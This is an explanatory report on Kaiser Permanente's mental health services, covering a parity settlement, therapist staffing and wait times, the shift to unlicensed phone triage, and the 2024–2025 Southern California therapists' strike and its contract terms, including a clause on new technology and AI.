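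Kaiser must also correct its provider directories at least every 90 days, make reasonable efforts to keep an adequate network, and recruit or contract with more providers "as necessary". It must report to the department every quarter for two years, starting with the quarter that began in April 2026. In these reports, Kaiser must identify any shortfall compared with other medical care and, in later ones, assess whether its remedies are working.

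#### Did Kaiser admit fault?

Kaiser's health plan acknowledged that it had to make sure the medical groups provided timely and appropriate care, and that it "at times failed to fulfill these oversight obligations". The groups' roles were unclear, and the plan did not have continuous access to their data on assessments and treatment plans. That lack of access is surprising for an organisation that combines insurer and clinic. Kaiser says it has since fixed the problem.

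Kaiser acknowledged that the department had alleged violations of the parity law, but did not admit to any. It did concede that its assessment of its own compliance had been insufficient. In return for the settlement, the department agreed not to issue a letter of findings. The allegations about networks and questionnaires therefore remain allegations, though some fairly damaging concessions support them. Settlements of this kind often include a clause denying liability, but the body of this agreement does not.

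The evidence is also getting old, since the department's review covered a period that ended in 2023, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Kaiser to pay $28.3M in parity settlement*. The article adds that Washington state had recently fined Kaiser over federal parity rules and that Georgia had fined it and ten other insurers under a similar state law. Federal regulators were not on a general parity campaign at the time. In May 2025 the Trump administration had announced a pause in enforcing parts of a Biden-era parity rule, PLANSPONSOR reported.

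### How staff can grow while patients still wait

In response to the charge of understaffing, Kaiser says it has 25 percent more licensed clinicians in Northern California than five years earlier and has doubled its mental health workforce over ten years.

The first figure is plausible. The union's Northern California unit had about 2,000 therapists in 2022, and about 2,400 people struck in March 2026. Both numbers are round, but they suggest growth of at least 20 percent in under four years, since the second would leave out anyone who worked that day. This growth counts against the claim that Kaiser has simply been cutting its therapists.

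The second figure is harder to interpret. Kaiser said in 2019 that its California mental health workforce had grown by 30 percent since 2015. If the ten years also start around 2015, and the count covers the same people, the workforce must have grown by another 54 percent since 2019, much faster than 25 percent in five years. Southern California may have grown faster than the north, or the larger figure may include unlicensed staff or a wider area. Membership also grew by 23 percent in the first four of the ten years, so a doubled workforce would mean at most 63 percent more staff per member.

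Neither percentage measures the original shortage. The table below uses an invented clinic whose patients wait four weeks between sessions, the low end of the range the union reported in 2022. Each row adds a change to the changes in the rows above.

| Invented example, one clinic | Weeks between a patient's sessions |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 4.0 |
| 25 percent more therapists | 3.2 |
| Patient care time rises from 15 to 20 percent of available hours | 3.4 |
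| 20 percent more patients in treatment | 4.1 |
| One patient in ten moves to an outside therapist | 3.7 |

Even with the extra therapists and no increase in patients, the gap between appointments stays well above the usual legal limit of ten business days. To cut it from four weeks to two, the clinic would need twice as many appointment hours for the same number of patients. With 20 percent more patients, hiring a quarter more therapists makes no visible improvement. Kaiser's hiring claim is still true, but patients wait longer than at the start.

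The number of patients can rise even if membership does not grow, because more members may seek help or those in treatment may stay longer. Faster first assessments also bring people into treatment sooner, which is a good outcome but adds to the queue for return appointments.

When therapists leave, a clinic has to replace them before it can grow. Suppose a clinic grows from 100 therapists to 125 over five years. If 17 percent leave each year, the Northern California rate in the year before the 2022 strike, it has to hire about 120 people. At 8 percent, roughly the earlier rate, it has to hire about 70. Each departure also leaves a caseload for someone else to take on, and patients have to start again with a new therapist. Turnover was also a problem in the rest of the state, where nearly 300 clinicians left Kaiser in the year before the strike.

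A count of licensed clinicians also leaves out how they spend their time. Some work part time, and others do assessments or crisis work. In its complaint about changes to phone screening, NUHW (2025) described licensed triage clinicians who typically spent 10 to 15 minutes on the phone with each new patient. The count includes these clinicians, but their triage calls provide no return appointments.

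In its first progress report under the state settlement, Kaiser Permanente said it had added thousands of outside providers since 2022. This could help a great deal, and for a patient who gets weekly sessions it may not matter who employs the therapist. But an employed therapist's schedule is full of Kaiser patients, while an outside therapist under contract may have room for two of them, or none, so the number of outside therapists added is not comparable to the number hired.

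### Which numbers would settle it

The federal agreement requires better reporting than the public has had so far, but it keeps some of the old weaknesses. Kaiser must report the percentage of first appointments that take place within ten business days, by county or medical centre, against a threshold of 80 percent. This improves on the averages that hid long waits in 2012. But the measure covers only providers in Kaiser's medical groups, so it excludes patients whom Kaiser refers to outside providers. A clinic could improve its score by referring out the people it cannot see in time, however long they then wait.

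The agreement is less strict about follow-up waits, for which it sets no 80 percent threshold. Kaiser will use a survey of providers that it already has to report to the state, and compare their answers with the legal limits. The survey cannot show how long each patient actually waited between sessions, which therapists and Kaiser have been arguing about since 2019.

The most informative figure from Kaiser's appointment records would be the share of patients, including those with outside therapists, whose next session came later than their therapist recommended. Therapists would need to record their recommendations before seeing which dates were free. The number of individual sessions patients get in their first three months would be a useful check, because a clinic can shorten the gap between appointments by ending treatment early. For staffing, appointment hours per thousand members would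 be far more informative than a headcount, and annual departures would show whether Kaiser can keep the people it hires.

The Labor Department may already have one of these numbers. Kaiser has to tell the department how many people are in each of the five groups it notified, including those who had a first assessment and no follow-up within three months. Some of them will have felt better or changed their minds, but if the group is a large share of everyone Kaiser assessed, that would be hard to explain by patients' choices alone.

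## How Kaiser changed phone screening from January 2024

Before a patient gets any of these appointments, someone has to decide what kind of care they need and how urgently, a step known as triage. In Northern California, Kaiser used to have licensed therapists do this. In January 2024, three months after the state settlement, it began sending new patients' calls to telephone service representatives, call-centre workers with no clinical licence who read out set questions and book appointments. The dispute had mostly been about whether Kaiser had enough therapists, but it now extended to which parts of the work needed one.

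The most detailed account of the change is in a complaint that NUHW (2025) sent to the DMHC on 17 July 2025. It is one side's account, but it includes photographs of Kaiser's scripts, which whistleblowers gave the union after Kaiser refused to provide copies.

### The call before 2024

A new patient who called Kaiser spoke to a triage clinician, who was a psychologist, social worker or other licensed therapist specially trained for these calls. New triage clinicians spent four weeks observing an experienced colleague, who then observed them. They generally took a year to become fully competent. In smaller areas, the therapists who did phone triage also covered psychiatric emergencies in hospital.

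The call usually took 10 to 15 minutes. The clinician took a brief history, asked about thoughts of self-harm or of harming others, made a preliminary diagnosis and chose the next step. She might send a patient in crisis to the emergency room, and book an urgent appointment within 48 hours for one who was at risk but not in crisis. Other patients got a first assessment within ten business days, or a referral to an outside provider or a specialist department such as addiction medicine. The clinician also explained how Kaiser's system worked and what would happen next.

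A clinician could depart from her usual questions when an answer or a tone of voice worried her. NUHW considers this flexibility especially important for children, who rarely tell their parents that they are suicidal. The clinician could ask the parent about sleep, appetite, lost friendships or trouble at school, which the parent might not have thought worth mentioning.

### The call on the One Mental Health line

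New patients now call Kaiser's One Mental Health line and reach a telephone service representative. The representatives work from home and need only a high school diploma. They introduce themselves as a "Mental Health Representative", which NUHW says leads many callers to think they are talking to a therapist.

The representative first asks adult callers about thoughts of hurting themselves or someone else, now or in the last five days. If the answer is yes, she must transfer the call to a licensed clinician immediately. If it is no, she asks about depression and anxiety. Callers who report either get questions about the past two weeks from the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire. One version of the script also has a question about hearing voices. Parents calling about a child get questions about suicidal thoughts, self-harm, violence and abuse.

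The answers determine which question comes next, so a caller may get one to four questions. The call typically lasts less than three minutes, and the representative enters the answers in the patient's medical record.

| Result of the call | Who gets it, according to NUHW |
|---|---|
| Immediate transfer to the Regional Triage Center, where licensed therapists work remotely | Callers who report thoughts of harming themselves or others |
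| Urgent appointment within 48 hours | Callers at risk but not in immediate crisis (since April 2025) |
| First assessment within ten business days, by video or at a local clinic | Callers whose answers do not suggest urgency |
| Outside provider, such as AbleTo, Grow Therapy, Two Chairs or, for children, Little Otter | Callers with "mild to moderate" symptoms |
| ADAPT, Kaiser's short, structured therapy programme for depression and anxiety | Adults with "mild to moderate" symptoms |
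| Health education class or addiction medicine | Callers whom the representative considers suitable |

Kaiser extended the system twice in 2025. In February it began sending returning patients' calls to the same call centre. Receptionists at local clinics had handled these calls, so this mostly moved work from one group of unlicensed staff to another.

The April change matters more because it let representatives book urgent appointments themselves. A manager in Kaiser's Oakland psychiatry department told staff that representatives could do this if patients said they were feeling worse or asked for an urgent appointment. Some people may well get an appointment faster, but no clinician first checks whether they can safely wait up to two days for it.

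### What Kaiser gains

In its reports to the state, Kaiser presents the new phone line as an improvement in access. Kaiser Permanente's *April 28, 2026 Quarterly Report for Q4 2025* (2026) describes a better "front door" in Northern California, with a single phone number and "fewer touch points and redundancies" before treatment starts. This claim has some merit, because under the old system a patient described the problem to a triage clinician and then again to another therapist at the first assessment. The 2023 state settlement criticised Kaiser for making patients explain their problems several times to different clinicians, as NUHW (2025) noted in an earlier complaint about Southern California.

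The change also saves therapists' time, though perhaps less than one would expect from the argument over it. Romeo (2026) reports in *Mental health workers say algorithmic triage is hurting patients* that Harimandir Khalsa, a triage clinician at Kaiser's Walnut Creek centre, takes almost two dozen calls a day. NUHW says representatives triage "thousands" of patients each week. If that means 3,000, about 26 full-time clinicians working at Khalsa's pace could handle the calls, or roughly 1 percent of the 2,400 therapists in the Northern California unit.

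Khalsa's team shrank from nine to three in just over three years. It is unclear whether the other six left Kaiser or moved to other work there. If they moved into therapy, that would have helped patients waiting for return appointments and eased the shortage the union had complained about for years.

Mistakes use up some of the time saved. Suppose a triage call takes a clinician 12 minutes, and sending a patient to the wrong place wastes an hour-long assessment. Kaiser would still save therapists' time unless the change led to a wasted assessment for more than one caller in five. Misdirected patients would have to wait again, and might have to take more time off work and pay for another appointment.

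### The cases therapists reported

NUHW said therapists had reported more than 70 cases since January 2025 in which the new system harmed or delayed a patient's care. In some, representatives failed to recognize that a patient was at high risk. In others, patients with addictions waited up to ten business days for a general assessment before getting a referral to addiction medicine. None of the script questions NUHW describes is about alcohol or drugs. Therapists also reported that representatives sent severely ill patients to outside providers, who sent them back to Kaiser.

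In the most serious case in the complaint, from March 2025, a new patient had recently attempted suicide, but more than five days before calling Kaiser. According to NUHW, the patient answered no to the question about the last five days, and the representative booked a first assessment more than a week away. The therapist who saw the patient found active suicidal thoughts and arranged an involuntary hold, and the patient went into hospital that day.

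The case points to a weakness in the adult script, since none of the questions NUHW describes covers past attempts. Therapists said the script's five-day period was not validated. Kaiser's script for children covers self-harm over the previous two weeks, and it is hard to see why the adult period is shorter. The five-day limit may not have caused this mistake, however, because the question also covers current thoughts, and NUHW says the patient had persistent thoughts of self-harm after the call. A patient who was having such thoughts during the call but did not want to mention them might also have said no to a clinician, although a clinician would have been more likely to notice or ask about the attempt.

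The 70 cases show that the system can fail and suggest how, but they cannot show how often. At 3,000 calls a week, representatives would have taken about 84,000 calls between January and mid-July 2025, so 70 cases would be one in 1,200 calls. The real number of errors is probably higher, since therapists can report only the mistakes they notice and have time to write up. NUHW called the cases a snapshot, and it was collecting them for a complaint against Kaiser, so it had no reason to look for calls that went well.

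The complaint also has no figures on how many patients triage clinicians missed under the old system, though they must have missed some, so it offers no comparison with the new one. *Can Digital Tools Fix Bias in Mental Health Triage?* (Rush, 2026) describes a study of more than 74,000 children's visits to emergency departments. Staff were more likely to underestimate how much care a child needed if the child was Black or Hispanic, or preferred Spanish to English. The study didn't cover calls to a mental health line, so it doesn't give an error rate for Kaiser's clinicians. But it is a good reason not to assume that professional judgement is reliable, and asking everyone the same questions removes one source of inconsistency. Rush favours combining standard questions with a clinician's judgement, but many callers to Kaiser's line speak only to the representative.

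Ilana Marcucci-Morris, the social worker on the union's bargaining committee, typically sees patients about two weeks after triage. She told CalMatters (*Kaiser used an algorithm — not clinicians — to triage mental health patients*, 2026) that their symptoms had become significantly more severe, and blamed mistakes in triage. However, if representatives send people with milder symptoms to outside providers, those who see Kaiser's therapists will be sicker on average even if every decision is correct. Khalsa's impression that as many as a third of her callers have struggled to get appropriate care has a similar limitation, because people who got what they needed from a representative have less reason to talk to her.

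Kaiser's records could show what share of patients given a routine appointment needed emergency care before it took place, and whether that share rose after January 2024. The comparison would have to allow for changes in who was calling, but regulators would learn far more from it than from another 70 cases.

### May a clerk use the answers?

Both sides accept that unlicensed staff can answer the phone and book appointments, but they disagree about what those staff may do with a caller's answers. SB 221 allows unlicensed staff to ask questions so that they can refer a caller to someone with a licence, but they may not "under any circumstances" use the answers to assess the caller or decide when the caller needs to be seen.

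If a caller reports suicidal thoughts, transferring them to a clinician fits this rule well. It is less clear that routine bookings do. A representative who hears nothing alarming gives the caller an appointment up to ten business days away, and therapists say no clinician reviews the decision. NUHW argues that the representative has used the caller's answers to decide how long they can wait. Kaiser could reply that ten business days is the ordinary legal limit and that the representative has only offered the standard appointment.

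If the representative has not triaged the caller, as that defence holds, someone with a licence still has to be available to do it. The law also requires health plans to offer triage by phone at all hours, with no more than a 30-minute wait, and it defines triage as a conversation with a physician, nurse or other qualified health professional. Kaiser Permanente says it has staff available around the clock for anyone in crisis. But triage is meant to find out how urgent a case is, and some callers in danger will not describe themselves as being in crisis.

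Kaiser's position looks weakest when a representative refers someone to an outside provider or ADAPT. According to NUHW, both are for patients with mild to moderate symptoms, so someone has to judge severity. Kaiser's published criteria for ADAPT use a PHQ-9 score, which takes nine questions, while the phone script has at most four. Kaiser could argue that clinicians set the rules in advance and the representative only follows them. The central legal question is probably whether following such a rule counts as using the answers to assess a patient, and the words "under any circumstances" favour the union.

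Robin Feldman, a law professor at UC Law San Francisco, told Capital & Main that the law requires a licensed professional to decide what level of care a patient needs. The outlet disclosed that it receives money from NUHW.

The DMHC had not settled the question when NUHW filed its complaint. Its February 2025 report on Kaiser said that professional standards require clinicians to screen for suicide risk during triage, which seems to support the union. But the report was based on a survey the department had opened in 2022, before the new phone line existed. Courthouse News' *Kaiser accused of illegally using clerical staff, algorithms to triage suicidal patients* (April 2025) noted that the state had not explicitly cited Kaiser for using clerks or algorithms in triage.

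The union also sees the phone line as a breach of parity. NUHW's *COMPLAINT*, a press release from the day of the filing, contrasts a patient with a sore throat, who gets a nurse, with one with severe depression, who gets a telephone representative. According to the complaint, Kaiser has licensed clinicians assess mental health patients who walk into a clinic. That makes it harder to justify less expertise on the phone, especially as the person answering cannot see the patient.

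### Kaiser's answer

Kaiser gave its fullest public reply three months before the Northern California complaint, in response to an earlier complaint about Southern California. Anderson (2025), in *Healthcare union alleges Kaiser Permanente illegally uses unlicensed clerks*, quoted Kaiser spokesperson Kathleen Campini Chambers as calling the allegations "simply false". She said clerks did only administrative work, made no clinical decisions, and knew to involve clinical staff if a caller needed immediate care. She also said that Kaiser monitored average call length for staffing purposes but set no time limit, and that clinicians do not make appointments in any other part of Kaiser.

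But Chambers also said that clerks used the screening questions to direct patients to "the most suitable and efficient type of appointment". That is difficult to do without using the answers, so the dispute is still about whether this is scheduling or assessment. Her comparison with other departments doesn't resolve it, because NUHW objects to the questions about symptoms and what follows from them, not to clerks making appointments.

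Kaiser later made similar statements. In July 2026 it said that clerical staff were trained to pass emergencies to clinicians, according to KQED's *‘Unacceptable’: San Francisco Officials Question Kaiser’s Approach to AI in Mental Health*. A month later Chambers told Romeo that licensed clinicians made triage decisions. This is true of callers whom representatives transfer to the Regional Triage Center, but for callers who speak only to a representative, it is true only if their bookings don't count as triage.

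NUHW said it had asked to bargain over the change and had sent Kaiser several requests for information, without success. It later filed a labour charge over the issue. The union wanted the DMHC to order Kaiser to stop using the system and to fine it substantially. A year later, in a separate complaint about Kaiser's online screening, NUHW (2026) described the phone practices as "still unaddressed". The department told CalMatters that it was investigating the online complaint and that details of its investigations were confidential, so the lack of a public decision on the phone line does not show which side it favours.

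### A script, a scoring rule or AI?

Kaiser's screening tools differ a good deal, although news coverage often describes them all as AI. A script is a set of written questions with instructions on what to ask or do next. A person reads the questions aloud and acts on the answers. A script could be printed on paper, and two people following it properly should usually reach the same result.

With a fixed scoring rule, someone decides in advance how many points each answer is worth and what each total means. In the PHQ-9, for example, each of the nine answers scores from zero to three points, and a total of 9 counts as mild depression while 10 counts as moderate. Software can add up the points instantly, but it does not learn from the patients it scores, so the rule stays the same until someone changes it.

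Machine learning, the technique behind most of what people now call AI, derives its rules from data. A developer might train a system on thousands of old patient records to predict who will need hospital care. The system could detect warning signs that nobody had written down, but it could also learn the biases in the records, and it may be hard to work out why it produced a particular result. Chatbots built on large language models also use machine learning. Rogers Behavioral Health, a Wisconsin-based provider whose workers have complained about patients going to the wrong level of care, uses an AI chatbot for intake, according to Romeo.

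The evidence suggests that representatives on the Northern California phone line follow a script. NUHW's July 2025 complaint describes them asking branching questions and choosing what to do next, but describes no software that scores the answers during the call. It mentions Lucet, a screening tool, only as an online questionnaire that patients complete before their first appointment. The union's press release nevertheless said that representatives "use an algorithm", and its 2026 complaint called the phone questions part of one. Any fixed series of steps is an algorithm in the broad sense, but the word makes the phone line sound more automated than the evidence shows.

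In Southern California, by contrast, clerks enter callers' answers into Lucet software, which calculates a score and guides the booking. Kaiser was describing this system when it referred to a "built in logic and algorithm". Romeo quotes the phrase in an article mostly about Northern California therapists, without making clear that it describes the South. Chambers told Anderson that Kaiser's screening tool used neither AI nor large language models. Lucet denied only the use of generative AI and large language models in clinical decisions, which would not rule out other kinds of machine learning.

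None of this evidence shows machine learning in the Northern California phone calls. Therapists could still be right that the new system is worse than the old one, since a bad script can miss a suicidal patient as easily as bad software can. The law on unlicensed staff applies whether or not the calls use machine learning. The technology also made little difference to therapists' jobs, because Kaiser could do much of their triage work by having call-centre staff ask four questions.

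## The 196-day strike in Southern California, 2024 to 2025

Nearly 2,400 Kaiser therapists in Southern California began an open-ended strike on 21 October 2024. They wanted more patient care time, higher pay and a pension that Kaiser had closed to new staff a decade earlier. Software was not among their main grievances, although by the union's account, clerks and scoring software had been sorting new mental health patients in the region since 2019. The strike lasted 196 days, and the union called it the longest by mental health workers in US history. The contract that ended it includes a clause on AI, which the union did not mention when announcing what it had won.

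### Three demands and Kaiser's answers

The union and Kaiser largely agreed on what the strike was about. The union named patient care time, wages and pensions as its core issues. Kaiser, quoted in LAist's *Mental health workers get pay increase, benefits*, listed "much higher wages, a different pension, and much less time spent treating patients". The two sides disagreed on whether meeting these demands would give patients more care or less.

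The union argued that better terms would keep therapists at Kaiser. NUHW's *Kaiser Mental Health Professionals Vote to Ratify Four-Year Contract* cites Kaiser figures showing that one in four Southern California therapists hired between January 2021 and August 2024 had left by the start of the strike. If Kaiser hired at a steady rate, about 14 percent of these newer therapists left each year. In Northern California, 17 percent of all therapists left in the year before the 2022 strike.

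Kaiser was nevertheless hiring faster than it was losing people. NUHW's *Kaiser mental health providers win contract in Southern California* (2022) reported about 1,900 workers in the bargaining unit in March 2022, so the unit grew by roughly a quarter in two and a half years. The union's departure figures are therefore better evidence that Kaiser had trouble keeping therapists than that its workforce was shrinking.

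#### Patient care time

Kaiser guaranteed full-time therapists in Southern California two hours of patient care time a week. The union wanted seven, as in Northern California. By 30 September 2024, the day the old contract expired, Kaiser was offering six hours. But those hours would have to cover all meetings and training, according to NUHW's *Bargaining update* from that day (2024). For associates, who are still working towards a licence, they would also have to cover supervision, leaving at least three hours less for patient care tasks.

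Kaiser said a union proposal could result in full-time therapists spending 40 percent or more of the week, or at least 16 hours out of 40, not seeing patients (quoted in California Insider's *2400 Kaiser Mental Health Workers Continue to Strike in California*). The seven guaranteed hours are less than half of that, so Kaiser was presumably also counting time for things like meetings.

Kaiser still had reason to worry about losing appointments. If managers had been booking patients into all five of the extra hours the union wanted, a therapist with 30 appointment hours a week would lose a sixth of them. As in 2022, better retention might make up for the lost hours, but only later.

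#### Wages

The previous contract had given therapists raises of 3, 2 and 2 percent, plus lump sums of 2 percent in the second and third years. For the next three years, the union asked for annual raises of 6, 5 and 5 percent, in line with what other Kaiser unions had won in 2023. It also asked for "equity adjustments" of 5, 5 and 4 percent to make up for earlier low raises and make salaries more competitive. Together, the raises and adjustments would compound to 34 percent.

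In mid-September, Kaiser was offering a 4 percent raise followed by three raises of 3 percent. By the end of the month, it was offering 5, 5, 4 and 4 percent, or 19 percent compounded over four years, with no back pay.

Kaiser Permanente's *National Union of Healthcare Workers (NUHW) Southern California Strike*, a notice to members, described the company's pay and benefits as at or above market averages. The union replied that Kaiser's therapists earned up to 50 percent less than comparable staff on the medical side, such as physical therapists. Both could be true if employers generally pay mental health therapists less. Kaiser's comparison is more relevant to retention, because a therapist thinking of leaving will look at what other employers pay therapists. The union's comparison supports the argument that Kaiser undervalues mental health care.

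#### The pension

Kaiser closed its traditional pension to Southern California therapists hired on or after 1 January 2015. Those hired earlier still earn a monthly pension based on their final pay and years of service. For newer therapists, Kaiser paid 6 percent of salary into individual retirement accounts, so their retirement savings depended on how their investments performed.

The union said recent Kaiser data showed that therapists without the pension were twice as likely to leave as those with it. How much the pension contributed is unclear from this comparison, because everyone with a pension had been at Kaiser since at least 2014, and people who have stayed in a job for ten years are generally less likely to leave it.

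The union had a stronger argument on cost. Using Kaiser's data, it calculated that the traditional pension would have been cheaper than the 6 percent contributions in 2021 and 2022. Over the ten years from 2013, the pension would have cost an average of $2,025 more per full-time employee per year, or just under a dollar an hour. Pension costs vary with investment returns, so the ten-year average is more informative than those two years alone. In September, Kaiser told the union that it was still considering retirement benefits. According to the union, Kaiser's negotiators could not explain why therapists should not have a pension like almost every other Kaiser employee.

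### From the walkout to mediation

The last bargaining session before the strike took less than an hour. The sides did not bargain between late October and mid-January, and the union blamed Kaiser for the gap. NUHW's *Majority of state legislators back workers in Kaiser mental health strike* (2024) reported that a majority of California's legislators signed letters in December urging Kaiser to resume bargaining and accept the union's proposals.

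The letters cited union research indicating that Kaiser was cancelling individual and group therapy sessions at "an alarming rate". Kaiser had promised members timely appointments during the strike, with another therapist if their own was on the picket line. It later said it had kept this promise, partly through a network of more than 13,000 mental health providers, though that figure does not show how many had room for Kaiser patients.

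Strikers had to find other income. The union set up a hardship fund and directed members to temporary work. Rula, a therapy company, offered $3,000 to Kaiser employees who saw their first patient there by mid-November, and NUHW assured members that Rula would not assign them Kaiser patients. The union also offered help with starting a private practice. This support made a long strike easier to sustain, but also gave therapists a chance to try alternatives to Kaiser.

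On 6 February 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom wrote to Kaiser's chief executive and the union's president, asking both sides to enter "focused mediation". Weeks after the Eaton and Palisades fires, he argued that the Los Angeles region would need its full mental health workforce. That month, police arrested several demonstrators at a protest in front of Kaiser's Hollywood medical centre.

Kaiser took nearly a month to agree to mediation, according to NUHW's *Kaiser Permanente has agreed to request for “focused mediation”* (2025). The mediators were Mark Ghaly, the former state health secretary, and Darrell Steinberg, the former Sacramento mayor who had mediated the 2022 settlement. Mediation was due to start on 10 March, but talks broke down that month and resumed only in April, as PBS SoCal's *Kaiser Strike Becomes the Longest Mental Health Strike Ever* (2025) reported.

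Eight strikers held a five-day hunger strike outside Kaiser's Los Angeles Medical Center in the second week of April. The union said bargaining picked up in the two weeks before the settlement, with the mediators' help. The effect of the hunger strike is hard to separate from that of the mediation, or from the strain on both sides of six months without a deal.

### The complaint about clerks and an algorithm

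On 8 April, during the week of the hunger strike, NUHW filed a complaint with the DMHC about how Kaiser screened new patients in Southern California. The union alleged that Kaiser had begun replacing licensed therapists with clerks and the Lucet scoring software in 2019 to cut costs, and that in most cases no licensed therapist reviewed the result.

Anderson reported that use of the software varied by location. Fred Seavey, the union's research director, told her that therapists' screening calls used to last up to 30 minutes and that Kaiser instructed clerks to finish theirs within two and a half minutes. Kaiser denied setting any time limit. According to the complaint, the new calls lasted under five minutes.

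The union asked the DMHC to stop the practice immediately and penalise Kaiser, citing the same state law it later used against the Northern phone line. Kaiser denied that clerks made clinical decisions or that the tool used AI, and called the charge that it was replacing experts with technology "unfounded".

Zhane Sandoval, one of the hunger strikers, worked in ADAPT, Kaiser's programme for milder cases. In a statement quoted by Courthouse News, Sandoval described it as "frighteningly common" to be assigned patients whose conditions were far too severe for the programme and who should have received immediate care. An ADAPT therapist is in a good position to notice such mistakes but can't judge how often the software assigns patients correctly.

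Sandoval also linked the problem to the strike, saying that therapists were so determined to win because Kaiser did not value mental health care as highly as medical care. That made the algorithm part of the union's case against Kaiser, but not necessarily a strike demand. The system was already about five years old when the strike began, and the union filed its complaint in the 25th week.

The complaint also came soon after the public release of the state's survey report on Kaiser. Courthouse News reported that, according to the department, Kaiser had failed to correct 19 of the 20 deficiencies identified in its 2022 investigation. In a March statement, Kaiser Permanente (2025) said that the deficiencies had not "gone unaddressed" and that the state had found no new ones. Both accounts could be true, since Kaiser may have started work on the deficiencies without yet correcting them.

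### What the strikers won

Kaiser and the union announced a tentative agreement on 4 May 2025, and the strike ended. Members ratified the contract by 1,937 votes to 31, according to NUHW. The contract runs until 30 September 2028. The table shows Kaiser's offers as of the end of September 2024.

| Issue | Union's demand | Kaiser's offer before the strike | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient care time | Seven guaranteed hours a week | Six hours, including meetings and training | Seven hours, five of them protected from booking |
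| Raises, added up | 30 percent over three years | 18 percent over four years | 20 percent over four years, plus a $2,500 bonus |
| Retirement benefits for staff hired since 2015 | Traditional pension | No firm offer | Cash balance pension from January 2027 |
| Extra hourly pay for bilingual work | $1.50, as in Northern California | $1, as before | $1.50 |
| Staffing and workload | New contract terms on both | Rejected | No hiring target or staffing ratio |

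The union described the result as five guaranteed hours, up from two. NUHW's *Kaiser Psych-Social Chapter Collective Bargaining Agreement* (2026) provides seven hours of "Patient Management Time", but managers may book appointments into two of them. Training counts towards the total, as it did in Kaiser's six-hour offer. The contract does not list meetings or supervision, but it allows for "comparable work". The guarantee applies to therapists who do individual and family therapy full-time in the psychiatry department, and those who do less of it get fewer hours. The guarantee took effect in early November 2025, 180 days after ratification.

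Pay rose by 5.5 percent on ratification and another 5.5 percent in October 2025, with raises of 5 percent due in October 2026 and 4 percent in October 2027. These compound to 21.5 percent, compared with 19 percent under Kaiser's offer. As Kaiser had insisted, the first raise was not backdated, so the $2,500 bonus was the only extra pay therapists got for the seven months since the old contract expired. Therapists with 20 or 25 years' service also got new pay steps worth about 2 percent each.

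The strikers gained little in pay compared with the wages they lost. A psychiatric social worker on the five-year step earned $56.83 an hour before the strike. If she stayed out for all 28 weeks and found no other work, she lost about $64,000. The higher raises would bring her roughly $7,000 more than Kaiser's pre-strike offer by the end of the contract. She would keep the higher salary after that, but it would take decades to make up the loss. For most strikers, the financial case for the strike must therefore rest largely on the pension or on its effect on later contracts.

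#### How the new pension works

In a cash balance plan, the employer keeps a notional account for each employee and credits it every year. From January 2027, Kaiser will credit therapists hired since 2015 with 6 percent of their pay. These credits will replace Kaiser's payments into their individual accounts, which were at the same rate. Kaiser will also credit interest of up to 9 percent, based on the annual return on the plan's investments.

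The union said the plan guarantees retirement income and shifts the risk of a market downturn to Kaiser. The contract only partly supports this. A therapist who leaves gets at least the total of Kaiser's 6 percent credits, but the interest depends on how the plan's investments perform. LAist's description of interest gains "not tied to the stock market" is doubtful unless the plan holds no shares. In exchange for the guaranteed minimum, therapists give up any annual return above 9 percent.

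The traditional pension is worth far more than the cash balance plan to someone who stays for a whole career. It pays 1.45 percent of final average monthly pay for each year of service. After 25 years, a therapist with a final average of $10,000 a month would get $3,625 a month, or $43,500 a year. A therapist who earned $120,000 a year for 25 years under the cash balance plan would end up with about $344,000 if the plan returned 5 percent annually. She would have to withdraw nearly 13 percent of that each year to match the traditional pension.

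Therapists get the 6 percent credit for a year only if they are still in the bargaining unit on 31 December. This could help with retention, because someone who leaves in November loses the whole year's credit, but it may only delay departures for a short time.

#### What the union did not win

NUHW acknowledged that the new pension was less generous than the standard one and that therapists would still earn up to 50 percent less than comparable medical staff. The five protected hours were also fewer than the seven in Northern California. "We did not accomplish everything that I believe we deserve," Adriana Webb, a medical social worker on the bargaining committee, told LAist. The union was sponsoring a bill in the state legislature to make the difference in compensation public.

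The contract does even less about staffing. It states an intent to distribute work equitably among therapists, but that would not reduce their total workload. If the strike shortens waits for patients, it will probably be because better terms persuade more therapists to stay.

Kaiser won more control over who provides care. NUHW's *Kaiser Psych-Social Chapter Collective Bargaining Agreement* for 2021 to 2024 let Kaiser use subcontractors only if doing so eliminated no union member's position. Under the new contract, Kaiser may change its model of care "in its sole discretion" and refer patients to outside providers whenever it judges that this would improve access or care. If that eliminates positions, Kaiser must give affected workers 60 days' notice of layoffs and preference for other openings. Therapists who lose their jobs and have no other work at Kaiser get three months' pay and benefits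 if they sign a separation agreement.

Kaiser highlighted the "new model of care" in its statement on the deal, but the union did not mention it when announcing the ratification. Accepting the model was a substantial concession for a union worried that its members would be replaced.

### The new technology clause

The 2021–2024 contract had no article on technology. The new one does, and it defines technology to include artificial intelligence. The union was already seeking such an article before the strike. At a bargaining session on 18 September 2024, it gave Kaiser a revised proposal on new technology, along with others on associates and employment status, according to NUHW's *Bargaining update* (2024), published the next day.

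The update does not particularly emphasize the technology proposal. Just before the walkout, the union said members were striking over the pension, wages, staffing and workload. Ten members gave their own reasons, and none mentioned AI or software, although two complained of an "assembly line system" of care. AI was a subject of bargaining in 2024, but the union did not present it as a reason to strike.

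Both sides acknowledge in the clause that new technology "is not intended to replace, but to assist" therapists in providing safe and effective care. During the later Northern California talks, NUHW (2026) quoted this as "is not to replace but to assist". The difference is small, but the original is more clearly a statement of intent. The clause also describes new technology as improving the quality and efficiency of care, so the union accepted that it could be useful.

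Kaiser also has some firmer duties. It must notify the union before introducing or modifying technology that materially affects therapists' working conditions and practice. If the union asks, Kaiser must bring in a joint committee to ensure that the technology is used in line with the clause's principles. For behavioural health, the committee has four managers and four union members. New technology may not jeopardise any therapist's licence, and it "should" support clinical decisions and leave therapists free to focus on assessing and treating individual patients.

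Kaiser does not need the union's consent, and the clause sets no minimum notice period. The committee makes recommendations but cannot block a system. If the union thinks Kaiser has broken the clause, it can go to arbitration but, as under the Northern contract, cannot strike while the contract is in force.

Suppose Kaiser introduced software to answer patients' messages and then eliminated ten therapists' positions. It would have to notify the union before introducing the software and, if asked, take the matter to the committee. The union would have a strong case if Kaiser skipped these steps. Even if Kaiser followed them, the union could argue that the software was replacing therapists, contrary to its agreed purpose. Kaiser could reply that it had acknowledged that purpose without promising to keep jobs, and that the contract gives it sole discretion over the model of care. The contract's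 wording makes it far from certain that an arbitrator would side with the union.

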